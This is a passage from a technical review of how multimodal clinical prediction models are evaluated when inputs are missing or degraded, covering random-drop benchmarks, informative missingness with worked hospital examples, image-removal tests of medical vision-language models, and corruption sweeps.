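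Zheng and colleagues compared six models on MuteBench, the largest random-drop test of physiological signals, which covers more than 125,000 samples. CLIMB and MIRA process each channel (one lead, sensor or measurement) separately before combining the results. ShaSpec calculates some features common to all channels and others specific to each. Flex-MoE, FuseMoE and Maestro are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends data to one of several sub-networks.

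The researchers tested each model on complete data, on data with channels deleted at p = 0.2 and 0.5, and on data with 20% or 50% of each channel's recording time blanked out in blocks. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 810 runs. The table gives AUROC on the complete data and on the data with channels deleted at p = 0.5.

| Dataset (channels) | CLIMB | MIRA | Flex-MoE | ShaSpec | FuseMoE | Maestro |
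|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR-UP, falls (30) | 0.989 → 0.978 | 0.976 → 0.936 | 0.855 → 0.752 | 0.914 → 0.887 | 0.937 → 0.780 | 0.991 → 0.962 |
| PTB-XL, ECG (12) | 0.838 → 0.803 | 0.830 → 0.813 | 0.772 → 0.707 | 0.865 → 0.846 | 0.677 → 0.602 | 0.883 → 0.848 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing, ECG (12) | 0.786 → 0.772 | 0.827 → 0.810 | 0.727 → 0.681 | 0.850 → 0.844 | 0.669 → 0.580 | 0.776 → 0.726 |
| Sleep-EDF, sleep stages (5) | 0.980 → 0.947 | 0.949 → 0.870 | 0.973 → 0.923 | 0.984 → 0.960 | 0.932 → 0.797 | 0.971 → 0.889 |
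| PPG-DaLiA, daily activities (9) | 0.942 → 0.904 | 0.937 → 0.912 | 0.930 → 0.876 | 0.959 → 0.936 | 0.927 → 0.870 | 0.956 → 0.864 |
| WESAD, stress (2) | 0.701 → 0.649 | 0.685 → 0.620 | 0.684 → 0.675 | 0.674 → 0.651 | 0.583 → 0.592 | 0.736 → 0.696 |
| MIMIC-IV, intensive care (30) | 0.782 → 0.708 | 0.741 → 0.681 | 0.760 → 0.696 | 0.656 → 0.615 | 0.811 → 0.736 | 0.805 → 0.729 |
| Challenge-2012, intensive care (42) | 0.697 → 0.667 | 0.742 → 0.697 | 0.767 → 0.717 | 0.610 → 0.607 | 0.806 → 0.616 | 0.812 → 0.714 |
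| CirCor, heart murmurs (78) | 0.649 → 0.645 | 0.601 → 0.560 | 0.567 → 0.539 | 0.678 → 0.677 | 0.655 → 0.606 | 0.796 → 0.755 |

The scores only partly support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that CLIMB and MIRA, the models that process channels separately, are the most stable when channels disappear. Averaged over the nine datasets, AUROC fell by 0.032 for CLIMB and 0.043 for MIRA, but by only 0.019 for ShaSpec. FuseMoE had the largest average fall, 0.091. On three of the signal datasets (Chapman-Shaoxing, Sleep-EDF and PPG-DaLiA), ShaSpec was the best model both before and after deletion. On the two intensive care datasets, however, it was the worst model before deletion, so its small fall there mostly reflects its low starting score. A report should therefore give the scores as well as the falls.

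The researchers also conclude that a model's architecture predicts its robustness better than its parameter count does. Their main example is FuseMoE, which they describe as a large model that did badly, but they give its size as about 256 million parameters in one place and about 5 million in another.

Rankings changed with the drop rate and with the type of gap. On PPG-DaLiA, Maestro was second of six on complete data and last at p = 0.5. On Challenge-2012, FuseMoE was fifth when half of the channels were deleted (AUROC 0.616) and first when half of each channel's recording time was blanked out (0.793). A developer who ran only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong model for the other conditions.

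Maestro's result on PPG-DaLiA also shows a limit of modality dropout. Maestro trained with a deletion rate that rose gradually to 40%. At p = 0.2, its AUROC fell by 0.025, to 0.931. At p = 0.5, it fell by 0.092, more than any other model's. Zheng and colleagues infer that dropout protects reliably only up to the highest rate used in training, and they advise developers to set that rate to cover the worst case they expect. The advice is sensible, but the comparison was uneven because the other five models had trained on data with 50% of the channels missing.

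Zheng and colleagues masked the training and validation data as well as the test data, except with Maestro. The scores at p = 0.5 therefore come from models trained with heavy random gaps, while the scores on complete data come from models trained without them. This comparison shows a developer what happens when the training and test data both have random gaps. A hospital that buys a finished model needs a different test, in which the model stays fixed and only the test records change. In that test, a model trained on complete records would probably lose more performance than the table suggests.

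MuteBench also deletes channels, which are not always whole modalities as a hospital record would list them. The 12 leads of an ECG overlap heavily. The six limb leads are different views of two independent signals, so any two of them are enough to calculate the other four from the raw recording. At p = 0.5, at least two of the six remain in 89% of records. A small drop in performance on PTB-XL is therefore weak evidence that a model could cope with a patient who has had no ECG, a case the test never creates.

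Finally, some of the original data were incomplete. The Challenge-2012 records contain only about 14% of the possible hourly measurements, so the researchers deleted channels from records that were already mostly empty.

### The same drop rate can mean different tests

Kan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MuteBench, used four of the same datasets but defined an input differently. They divided the PTB-XL leads into three groups and deleted whole groups. At p = 0.2, 51% of records stay intact with three groups, compared with 7% with 12 separate leads, as in MuteBench. Even within *PAMF*, the Chapman-Shaoxing ECGs count as 12 inputs and the PTB-XL ECGs as three, so "20% missing" removes an average of 2.4 inputs from a Chapman-Shaoxing ECG and 0.6 from a PTB-XL ECG.

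Under this protocol, Kan and colleagues' model had the best F1 on all four datasets at p = 0.2. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. The gains in AUROC were smaller. On PTB-XL the model scored 0.878 against 0.872 for Maestro, and on Chapman-Shaoxing MIRA was slightly ahead of it, 0.827 to 0.823. Kan and colleagues credit the gains to reconstructing the missing signals. But when Zheng and colleagues reconstructed deleted ECG leads with another method, AUROC fell by 0.006 to 0.028 for all three models they tried. Whether reconstruction helps may depend on the method and on training it together with the prediction model, as Kan and colleagues did.

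Rheude and colleagues define the rate in another way. For a dataset with three modalities, a rate of 15% means that 15% of patients lack exactly one modality and another 15% lack exactly two. On average, each modality is missing in 15% of records, as it would be in a random-drop test with p = 0.15. But in that test only 5.7% of patients would lack exactly two modalities, so a model that performs poorly with a single remaining input would score better. A report should therefore include the share of patients with each number of missing inputs.

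Their comparison also gives reason to be cautious about rankings. They rebuilt 19 published methods for combining modalities and tested them on nine datasets, the largest with 488,131 people and 23 modalities. The baseline was deliberately simple, with one encoder per modality followed by a transformer with attention masking. They tuned every method. No method was likely to beat the baseline by more than one percentage point, and the best candidate had about a 30% chance of doing so. On a hospital dataset of X-rays, ECGs and laboratory values, three methods designed for missing data performed much like the baseline at every missing rate.

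One of the three was ShaSpec, which did very well on the signals in MuteBench. The datasets and the tuning both differed. Zheng and colleagues used each model's published settings, so some of the gaps between models in MuteBench may reflect how well those settings suited each dataset.

Rheude and colleagues also point to leakage in the public code for a method called IMDer. Users are told to train first on complete data and then to continue on the same dataset with modalities removed, so the model has already learned from the values that the experiment treats as missing. Rheude and colleagues avoid this by fixing the masks for each part of the data before any training begins.

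### What the test can show

A random-drop test is a good check that the software works. It shows whether the system returns a usable output for every pattern, including patterns the developers never tried. Some failures are easy to miss from AUROC alone. On Challenge-2012 at p = 0.2, ShaSpec still had an AUROC of 0.645, but its F1 was 0.000. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the model's yes-or-no decisions, which must be usable in an alarm system. The two metrics can also fall by different amounts. For Flex-MoE on PPG-DaLiA at p = 0.5, F1 fell by 0.152 and AUROC by 0.054.

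The test also shows which inputs the model relies on, if the evaluator reports results for each pattern of missing inputs. The loss without the X-ray minus the loss with every input measures how much the model relies on the X-ray when it has all the others. Two inputs that carry the same information can both look unimportant on this measure, because the model can use one when the other is missing. The evaluator should therefore also delete such inputs together. The audit will already have found many of them, since they often go missing together.

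The third use is comparing models. If the models are tested on the same patients with the same masks, and their developers have tuned them with equal care, a consistent difference under a given pattern is good evidence that one model handles that random gap better. This difference does not show that the same model will do better on records that are really incomplete.

### Why a flat curve is ambiguous

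If a model's score hardly changes as p rises, the other inputs may be making up for the missing ones, as the developer hopes. But it's also possible that the model never used the deleted input, or that the test can be passed without it. Recent work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, gives many examples of both problems.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, each with a short case description and at least one image, and then removed the images. On the *JAMA* questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% and GPT-4o's from 69.9% to 68.9%. On the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, GPT-5's fell from 80.9% to 67.6% and GPT-4o's from 66.9% to 37.3%. GPT-4o looked almost perfectly robust on the first set and very fragile on the second, so a small drop in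 accuracy can depend heavily on the questions used.

The researchers then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Without it, GPT-5 got 37.7% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned which answers tend to go with which questions, or had seen some of the questions in training. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it frequently refused to answer. A clinician might prefer a refusal to a lucky guess, but accuracy scores count refusals as errors.

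In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the same on a larger scale when they removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer without images. These percentages are not corrected for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with the image would keep 62.5% of that accuracy by guessing at random without it.

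Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They trained a small text-only language model on a chest X-ray benchmark's public questions, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image-reading models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. If a test had dropped the images at random, the model's curve would have been perfectly flat, and it would still have had the top score.

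The result also depends on how the evaluator signals that an input is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy fell markedly when they told a model there was no image and asked it to guess. When they said nothing, models often described an image that did not exist. A test of a clinical model should therefore signal a missing input exactly as the hospital's system will.

Not all models produce flat curves. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), five small models lost between 6.9 and 19.6 points on multiple-choice medical questions without the images. Two of them ended at 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because they tended to pick the same answer position. Results can also vary by question type within one test. In *SurgCheck* (2026), which used questions about images of surgery, a model's accuracy at naming the surgeon's action fell only from 79.4 to 72.6 without the image,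 but questions that needed spatial understanding depended much more on it. An average over all questions would hide this difference.

Swapping the input gives clearer evidence than removing it. Lotfinia and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a particular finding was present. They then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A model that uses the X-ray should change its answer mainly when the correct answer changes.

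Mistral-Small-4's answers hardly depended on what the X-ray showed. It changed 15% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite answer and 14% when the new X-ray had the same answer. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48% and 26%. Both models might have seemed fairly robust if the X-ray had only been removed, because Mistral-Small-4 then kept 86% of its correct answers and Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64%. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, whatever the image.

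Consistent answers can mislead in other tests too. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured how often models change their answers when someone rewords the question. One of the more consistent models, MedGemma-27B, also gave the same answer without the image 84–89% of the time, so some of its consistency may come from ignoring the image.

An evaluator can adapt both ideas to a clinical risk model. The first check is to swap each patient's X-ray for another patient's, leave the other inputs alone and see whether the predictions get worse. The second is to train another model without X-rays as a control. If the full model is no better than the control on complete records, a flat curve shows only that the X-ray added nothing. If the full model is clearly better on complete records and about as good as the control when the X-ray is missing, it uses the X-ray and handles its absence well. Its curve will slope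 downwards, but it may still be the better choice, because a model that falls from 0.90 to 0.86 is more accurate throughout than one that stays at 0.80.

A model can also depend on having an image without depending on the part that shows the lesion. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None reported a lesion when shown a blank image, so a removal test would suggest that they relied on the image. The researchers then used software to erase only the lesion and fill the area with plausible tissue. The models still reported a lesion in 41–62% of the erased images, compared with 9–31% of unedited images from other cases without a lesion.

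The software may have left traces of some lesions. But the models reported 43% of the lesions in 20 images where specialists had accepted the erasure, so they were probably responding to the question or the surrounding tissue. Random deletion of whole inputs cannot detect this, because it removes the surroundings along with the lesion.

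## Why a random-drop score can differ from the score in a hospital

Researchers often run random-drop tests to learn how a model will perform in use. *The Multimodal Paradox* (2025), for instance, uses independent random deletion to measure performance at deployment. It gives patients' finances, incomplete records and limited access to specialist tests as reasons for missing data. These causes affect some patients far more than others, but random deletion gives every patient the same chance of missing data. The formulas for the two scores show when this difference matters.

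### Two expected losses

Let z stand for everything about a patient, whether or not anyone recorded it, and let ℓ(r, z) be the model's loss on that patient when it receives only the inputs in pattern r. The random-drop score and the expected loss in the target hospital are then

S(p) = E_test[ Σᵣ wₚ(r) ℓ(r, z) ]

H = E_hospital[ Σᵣ π(r | z) ℓ(r, z) ].

E_test averages over the test patients, and E_hospital averages over the patients for whom the hospital will run the model. The weight wₚ(r), from the previous section, is the same for every patient. The weight π(r | z) is the chance that a patient like z has pattern r when the model runs, so it can depend on age, severity, the time of day or a doctor's impression.

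*Missing data and prediction* (Mercaldo and Blume, 2018), which proposed pattern submodels, gives an equivalent formula for the hospital's loss. It multiplies the share of patients who have each pattern by the mean loss among those patients, then adds up the results. For each pattern, the random-drop score instead uses the mean loss among all test patients. Neither formula applies to a pooled AUROC.

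The two scores are certain to agree under four conditions. The hospital must produce every combination of gaps as often as the test does. The test patients must have the same case mix as the hospital's patients. A patient's chance of having a given pattern must be unrelated to the model's loss on that patient. Finally, the hospital's software must present a gap to the model exactly as the test did. If the case mix and the software match, the difference between the scores is

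H − S(p) = Σᵣ [π(r) − wₚ(r)] L(r) + Σᵣ Cov(π(r | z), ℓ(r, z)),

where π(r) is the share of the hospital's patients with pattern r and L(r) is the mean loss when every patient has it. The first sum measures the effect of wrong pattern frequencies. The second is a covariance, which is positive when the patients most likely to have a pattern are also those on whom the model does worst under that pattern. MCAR data make the second sum zero, but they can still have the wrong frequencies.

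### Wrong frequencies and shared causes

A single drop rate rarely matches how often each kind of data is missing in a hospital. In the cohort of Liang and colleagues, 93% of patients had no chest X-ray image, but only 35% had no discharge summary. *GLR-MM* (2026) predicts death from five kinds of data on 9,620 intensive care stays, and its robustness test removes each kind independently at the same rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. The test therefore makes laboratory results as likely to be missing as chest X-rays, although almost every intensive care patient has blood tests.

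A test that drops each input at the right rate can still produce the wrong combinations of missing inputs, as the counts from Liang and colleagues showed. Suppose that two inputs are each missing for 20% of patients. If the gaps are independent, 4% of patients lack both inputs, but 20% do if one cause, such as a transfer from another hospital, removes both. A model that is wrong for 5% of patients when it has both inputs, 8% when it has one and 30% when it has neither would have an error rate of 7.0% with independent gaps and 10.0% with the shared cause.

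The error rate in a hospital can also be lower than in the random-drop test. If doctors always order at least one of two scans, no patient lacks both, 40% lack one, and the error rate is 6.2%.

This problem is easy to fix if the evaluator has reported the loss for each pattern, because the hospital's own pattern frequencies can then replace wₚ(r). This substitution corrects only the first sum.

The frequencies of missing-data patterns also matter during training. Modality dropout trains a model to minimise its average loss over randomly drawn patterns. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* that a model trained on this average can be worse for a given pattern than the best rule for that pattern. With squared error, the extra loss is at least the mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions. The extra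 loss disappears if the model is flexible enough to match the best rule for every pattern at once. Otherwise, the frequencies used in training affect which patients get the worse predictions.

### Two hospitals that each miss half their scans

The covariance is harder to notice because it can be large even when every frequency in the test matches the hospital's. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 200 with severe disease and 800 with mild disease. For severe patients, a model is wrong 10% of the time with a CT scan and 40% without one. For mild patients, it is wrong 4% of the time with a scan and 6% without. Suppose for now that the evaluator has a CT scan for all 1,000 patients and deletes half of the scans at random.

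Hospital A scans its sicker patients more often, so the CT is missing for 10% of severe patients and 60% of mild ones. Hospital B cannot move its sickest patients to the scanner, so the CT is missing for 90% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones. Each hospital is missing 500 scans. The table gives the number of patients in each group and, after the arrow, the expected number of errors.

| | Severe, with CT | Severe, no CT | Mild, with CT | Mild, no CT | Total errors | Error rate |
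|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drop, p = 0.5 | 100 → 10 | 100 → 40 | 400 → 16 | 400 → 24 | 90 | 9.0% |
| Hospital A | 180 → 18 | 20 → 8 | 320 → 12.8 | 480 → 28.8 | 67.6 | 6.8% |
| Hospital B | 20 → 2 | 180 → 72 | 480 → 19.2 | 320 → 19.2 | 112.4 | 11.2% |

All three rows have the same model, patients and number of missing scans. Losing the scan raises the error rate by 30 percentage points for a severe patient and by 2 points for a mild one. Hospital A is missing scans mostly for mild patients, while Hospital B is missing them disproportionately for severe patients. The covariance is −2.2 points for A and +2.2 points for B.

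An evaluator cannot find a hospital's error by setting the drop rate to the share of scans the hospital lacks. The random-drop error is 5.2% with every scan present and rises by 0.76 percentage points for each 10% of scans deleted. It equals Hospital A's error at a drop rate of about 21% and Hospital B's at about 79%, although both hospitals lack 50% of their scans.

Both patterns occur in practice. *Comparison of whole-body computed tomography vs selective radiological imaging*, a meta-analysis of trauma care, pooled mortality from ten studies with 26,210 patients. In five of the studies, patients who had a whole-body CT had worse injuries than those who did not, as in Hospital A. In another, patients without the scan had worse injuries. An evaluator therefore cannot infer which pattern applies from the type of scan alone.

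Stroke care is an example closer to Hospital B. In *Exploring the role of in-patient magnetic resonance imaging use*, 16.6% of stroke inpatients without an MRI died in hospital, against 3.3% of those who had one. Patients who died early had less time to get a scan, which probably explains part of the gap. But the reason doesn't change the bias for a model that predicts death, because patients without an MRI were still much more likely to die.

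### Testing only on complete records

The 9.0% figure is based on the assumption that the evaluator had a CT for every patient, but many tests use only complete cases. In Hospital A, 180 of the 500 patients with a CT are severe (36%). In Hospital B, 20 of the 500 patients with a CT are severe (4%). The true share of severe patients in both hospitals is 20%.

At p = 0.5, the error rate averages 25% for severe patients and 5% for mild ones. The random-drop scores on complete cases are therefore

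- Hospital A: 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 5% = 12.2%
- Hospital B: 0.04 × 25% + 0.96 × 5% = 5.8%.

The model appears to do twice as badly in Hospital A as in Hospital B, although it is much more accurate in A. Hospital A scans sick patients, so its test set is full of difficult cases, while B's test set leaves out most of the patients on whom the model fails. A health system that used these scores to decide where to introduce the model would choose Hospital B, where it is less accurate.

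Patients with complete records can differ from other patients in more than severity. *Pre-Stroke Disability, Stroke Severity and Systemic Inflammation Outweigh Malignancy* describes a stroke centre where only 281 of 1,303 patients had an MRI, and 56.5% of the patients in the final analysis had cancer. The researchers think that doctors were more likely to refer patients with cancer for an MRI because their strokes often have no obvious cause and can resemble metastases. A random-drop test on that centre's complete records would largely measure how the model handles stroke in cancer patients.

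Complete cases can also mislead about which input matters. In *ICYM2I*, Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 records with two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an outcome that occurs only when both are 1. The inputs are equally useful, and on the full data each had an AUROC of about 0.83 by itself. They then removed the second input and the outcome from half of the records, with the chance of removal depending on the first input. On the remaining records, AUROC was 0.66 for the first input and 0.93 for the second. The published formula makes removal more likely when the first input is 1, but these scores fit the reverse, with 80% of records kept when the first input is 1 and 20% when it is 0.

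The cause is the same as in the two hospitals. Most of the remaining records had a 1 for the first input, so that input no longer separated the patients well. A developer who saw only these records might conclude that the first input was hardly worth collecting.

### Reweighting by severity

If the record shows which patients are severe, the evaluator can correct the case mix by giving more weight to the kinds of patients who are under-represented among the complete cases. Hospital A scanned 180 of its 200 severe patients, so each scanned severe patient counts as 200/180 = 1.11 patients. It scanned 320 of its 800 mild patients, so each scanned mild patient counts as 800/320 = 2.5. In Hospital B, the weights are 10 for severe patients and 1.67 for mild ones.

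After weighting, both test sets represent 200 severe and 800 mild patients, and the random-drop score is 9.0% in each. Weighting corrects the case mix, but to show the difference between the hospitals, the evaluator must also delete scans at each hospital's own rates. These are 10% for severe patients and 60% for mild patients in Hospital A, and 90% and 40% in Hospital B. The scores are then 6.8% for Hospital A and 11.2% for Hospital B, as in the full table. The weights are a form of inverse probability weighting, which the section on really incomplete records covers in detail.

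The corrected score for Hospital B is right on average but imprecise, because its information about severe patients comes from only 20 people, each counted ten times. One more error among them when the CT is deleted would raise the hospital's estimated error rate by 0.9 points. If Hospital B had never scanned a severe patient, no weighting could have corrected the score. Choi and colleagues list among the assumptions of their correction that every kind of patient has some chance of a complete record and that the data are MAR.

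The repair fails if doctors decide whom to scan on the basis of something that nobody wrote down. Suppose that the 20 severe patients whom Hospital B did scan were the steadiest ones, as judged at the bedside. Without the CT, the model would be wrong for only 3 of them (15%), while it is still wrong for 40% of the 180 severe patients who were too unstable to scan. The hospital's real error rate is unchanged at 11.2%. But the reweighted test uses the 15% figure for all severe patients:

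0.2 × (0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 10%) + 0.8 × (0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 4%) = 6.7%.

The evaluator weighted correctly by severity and used the hospital's real deletion rates, but still missed two-fifths of the errors. Nothing in the complete records shows this, because the gaps depend on an unrecorded suspicion and, as Mitra and colleagues note, nobody can observe the structure of such gaps. However, if Hospital B knows what happened to its 180 unscanned severe patients, it can run the model on their records as they are and count the errors.

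### When the absence is itself a clue

In the two-hospital example, the model's error for a given kind of patient depended only on whether it had the scan. A model trained on real records can also learn from whether a scan is missing, which changes how it behaves when a test removes the scan.

Catoire and colleagues studied 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, of whom 147 had severe injuries. One input was whether the patient needed oxygen to keep their blood oxygen level up. This entry was missing for 32.7% of the severe patients and 13.7% of the others, although the researchers had expected that staff might skip pulse oximetry in patients who did not look badly hurt.

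These figures show how a random-deletion test can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one model uses only whether the oxygen entry exists. In Bordeaux, 39.7% of patients without the entry had severe injuries, compared with 17.8% of those with it, and the model predicts these rates for the two groups. A simpler model ignores whether the entry is missing and predicts the overall rate, 21.7%, for everyone. Among patients whose entry is really missing, the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) is 0.239 for the first model and 0.272 for the simpler one.

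Now suppose an evaluator deletes the entry at random from the patients who have one. Only 17.8% of these patients are severe, but the first model predicts a 39.7% chance for each. Its Brier score is 0.194, compared with 0.148 for the simpler model. The simpler model therefore scores better on the random-drop test, although it would do worse on the hospital's real gaps.

A full model's gain from such clues in Bordeaux is less certain. Catoire and colleagues found an overall Brier score of 0.165 for pattern submodels, which use the gaps, and 0.228 for multiple imputation, which does not. But predicting 21.7% for every patient would score about 0.170. Pattern submodels barely improved on that, and multiple imputation did worse, so the comparison gives little evidence about the value of the gaps.

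Two definitions of informative absence are in use. *The Missing Indicator Method* (2022) calls missingness informative whenever the pattern and the outcome are related. Catoire and colleagues call it informative only if the relation remains once the recorded values are known. If Hospital A records severity, and severity explains both who is scanned and the outcome, a missing scan is informative under the first definition but not the second. Under either definition, the hospital's error is 6.8% and the random-drop score is 9.0%. Showing that gaps add no information to the recorded values therefore does not show that the two scores will agree.

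A model that learns from gaps in the data can also misjudge risk if the hospital starts to record more. In simulations, *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022) found that models with missingness indicators underestimated the average risk when gaps had depended on the outcome during development but no data were missing in use.

### When the software marks gaps differently

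Even when a test has the right patients and the right values missing, its score can be wrong if the test and the hospital handle missing values differently. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) simulated 600 scenarios in which a risk model had two predictors, one of them sometimes missing. They compared the model's performance under the method a hospital would use for missing values with its performance under other methods.

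When the hospital filled gaps with the average value, every other method used in testing gave a biased estimate, even when the data were MCAR. The study recommends using the same imputation method in development, testing and deployment whenever the hospital will run the model on incomplete records. The simulations used only two predictors and logistic regression, but the principle is general because filling a gap with a different value changes the model's input.

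A random-drop test might mark a missing input with a learned "missing" token, while the live system sends a zero or a six-month-old X-ray report. Comparing the test's inputs with the live data feed, as in the audit, will show such differences.

Deleting a modality can also leave traces that a real absence would not. *GLR-MM* uses both chest X-rays and clinical notes from the first 24 hours. If a doctor writes "large effusion on chest X-ray" in a note, deleting the image leaves the finding in the text. A patient who never had the X-ray would have no such sentence. The random-drop score is then too good, so the evaluator should remove such mentions or delete the note along with the image.

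### Is random dropping a conservative worst case?

An evaluator could still defend the random test as deliberately harsh. Doctors usually order the tests that matter, so the patients missing a test should be those who need it least. Random deletion also removes scans from patients who needed them, and it removes any information that a missing scan would carry about the patient. On this argument, a model that copes with random deletion should cope with missing data in a hospital. The names of some tests encourage this view. Kan and colleagues call their 50% deletion rate a "high-missingness stress test", although they do not claim that it sets a limit on errors in real use.

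The argument is sound for Hospital A, where the random-drop score of 9.0% is higher than the real error rate of 6.8%. It assumes that doctors choose well and that they can get the tests they choose. The second assumption fails at Hospital B, where doctors may want a CT for every severe patient but cannot safely move most of them.

The average error under random deletion is also lower than the worst-case error at the same deletion rate, unless every choice of patients gives the same error. This is because deleting 500 scans at random gives, on average, the mean error over every possible choice of 500 patients. In the example, the error rate ranges from 6.2%, when 500 mild patients go unscanned, to 11.8%, when all 200 severe patients and 300 mild ones go unscanned. The random-drop score of 9.0% is halfway between the two.

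Raising the drop rate does not reliably help. If the evaluator deletes every CT, the error rate for the full 1,000 patients is 12.8%, which is a true upper limit as long as the model never does better without the scan. But on Hospital B's complete cases, deleting every CT gives only

0.04 × 40% + 0.96 × 6% = 7.4%,

well below the real 11.2%. The harshest possible random-drop test is still too optimistic, because the patients who cause most of the errors are not in it.

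Experiments with structured masks also count against the defence. In *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV and made the gaps in the data depend on patients' age and severity of illness. Every method they tested did worse than it did with completely random gaps. This is striking because young and less severely ill patients had the most gaps, as in Hospital A.

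Part of the explanation may be that important inputs are missing together. To reach an overall missing rate of 30%, the study's procedure has to remove both the laboratory values and the vital signs of every young patient with low severity. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which inputs are missing together as well as on which patients are missing them.

Models fail most severely when they rely on a modality's absence to predict the outcome. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes an experiment on hospital records in which the researchers removed one modality from up to 80% of the training patients, all with the same outcome. They then tested the models on patients for whom the link between absence and outcome was reversed. The AUROC of a standard fusion model fell to 0.385, worse than guessing. A model that skips missing inputs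 lost only about 10%. A complete reversal is unlikely in a hospital, but random deletion would have broken the link without reversing it.

*Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) reports a smaller difference. AUROC was only slightly lower when unusually high or low values were hidden than when gaps depended on recorded data. The experiment used one fairly complete breast cancer dataset and had no completely random gaps for comparison, so it doesn't test the defence directly.

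A random-drop test may also rank models incorrectly. Zheng and colleagues cite work on intensive care data in which the ranking of imputation methods changed depending on whether the gaps were random, long and continuous, or specific to one sensor.

An evaluator can calculate a conservative error rate by measuring how much accuracy each patient group loses when an input is missing, then assuming that the hospital's missing inputs fall in the groups that lose most. In the example, this gives 11.8% for any hospital with the same patients and half of its scans missing. The figure covers both A and B, but only if the evaluator has enough severe patients with scans to measure their loss of accuracy, and if those patients resemble the ones nobody could scan.

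## Corruption sweeps: testing with degraded inputs

An input can be present but wrong, such as an ECG full of muscle noise or a laboratory result with the wrong unit. Deletion tests do not cover this, because the model may rely on the corrupted input instead of falling back on the others, as it can when an input is missing. The fusion rule of Palo and colleagues omits an absent ECG from the sum but includes a noisy one with whatever weight the network gives it.

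### How a sweep is built

A corruption sweep needs a set of operators, which are functions that each damage an input in one way, and a severity scale for each operator. The usual design comes from ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, with 15 types of damage at five levels. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives their definition of corruption robustness:

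E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

where x is an input, y the correct answer, f the model and c an operator from the chosen set. It is the chance that the model is right on a damaged input, averaged over the operators. Evaluators usually give every operator and level equal weight, because they do not know how often each kind of damage occurs. That choice is as arbitrary as a single drop rate.

In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) built a medical corruption benchmark by applying seven operators at five severity levels to five kinds of image, which gives 175 damaged test sets. For each operator, they add up the model's errors over the five levels and divide by the errors of a baseline model. The average of these ratios is the mean corruption error, which reflects ordinary accuracy as well as robustness. A model that makes half as many errors as the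 baseline on both clean and damaged images scores 0.5, even if damage doubles the errors of both models. Imam and colleagues ask developers to train only on clean images, since an operator used in training no longer tests how a model handles unfamiliar damage.

The evaluator must also decide whether to damage one modality at a time or several together. With three modalities and three levels of damage, testing each modality separately takes nine runs, while testing every combination takes 63. Separate tests show which inputs the model is sensitive to. But a restless patient can spoil the X-ray and the ECG together, so the evaluator should add joint damage for inputs that are likely to fail for the same reason. Each sweep should also include a run with the input deleted, so that the evaluator can tell whether a damaged input is worse than none. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) includes a no-image baseline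 alongside its 133 damaged settings.

### A worked case: X-rays, ECGs and laboratory values

Palo and colleagues damaged one input at a time in 1,918 test records, three-quarters of them from patients with an enlarged heart. Their X-ray operator is

x̃ = (1 − β)x + βB_k(x) + ηε,

where B_k replaces each pixel with the average of a k × k square around it, β is the share of the blurred image in the mix, and ηε is random noise with standard deviation η. For the ECG, they add noise and clip the signal to the range from −1 to 1. For the laboratory values, they use x̃ = (1 − α)x + αu, where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

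| Setting | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: width of the blurring square in pixels (k) | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| X-ray: share of the blurred image (β) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| X-ray: noise (η) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| ECG: noise (η) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Laboratory values: share of random numbers (α) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The next table gives AUROC for their model and Flex-MoE, one of their comparison models. On clean inputs, their model scored 0.758 and Flex-MoE scored 0.757. Scores varied by about 0.01 to 0.02 between training runs.

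| Model | Affected input | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Input deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo and colleagues | X-ray | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.685 |
| Palo and colleagues | ECG | 0.758 | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.728 |
| Palo and colleagues | Laboratory values | 0.765 | 0.768 | 0.769 | 0.766 |
| Flex-MoE | X-ray | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.757 | 0.688 |
| Flex-MoE | ECG | 0.751 | 0.727 | 0.711 | 0.716 |
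| Flex-MoE | Laboratory values | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.765 |

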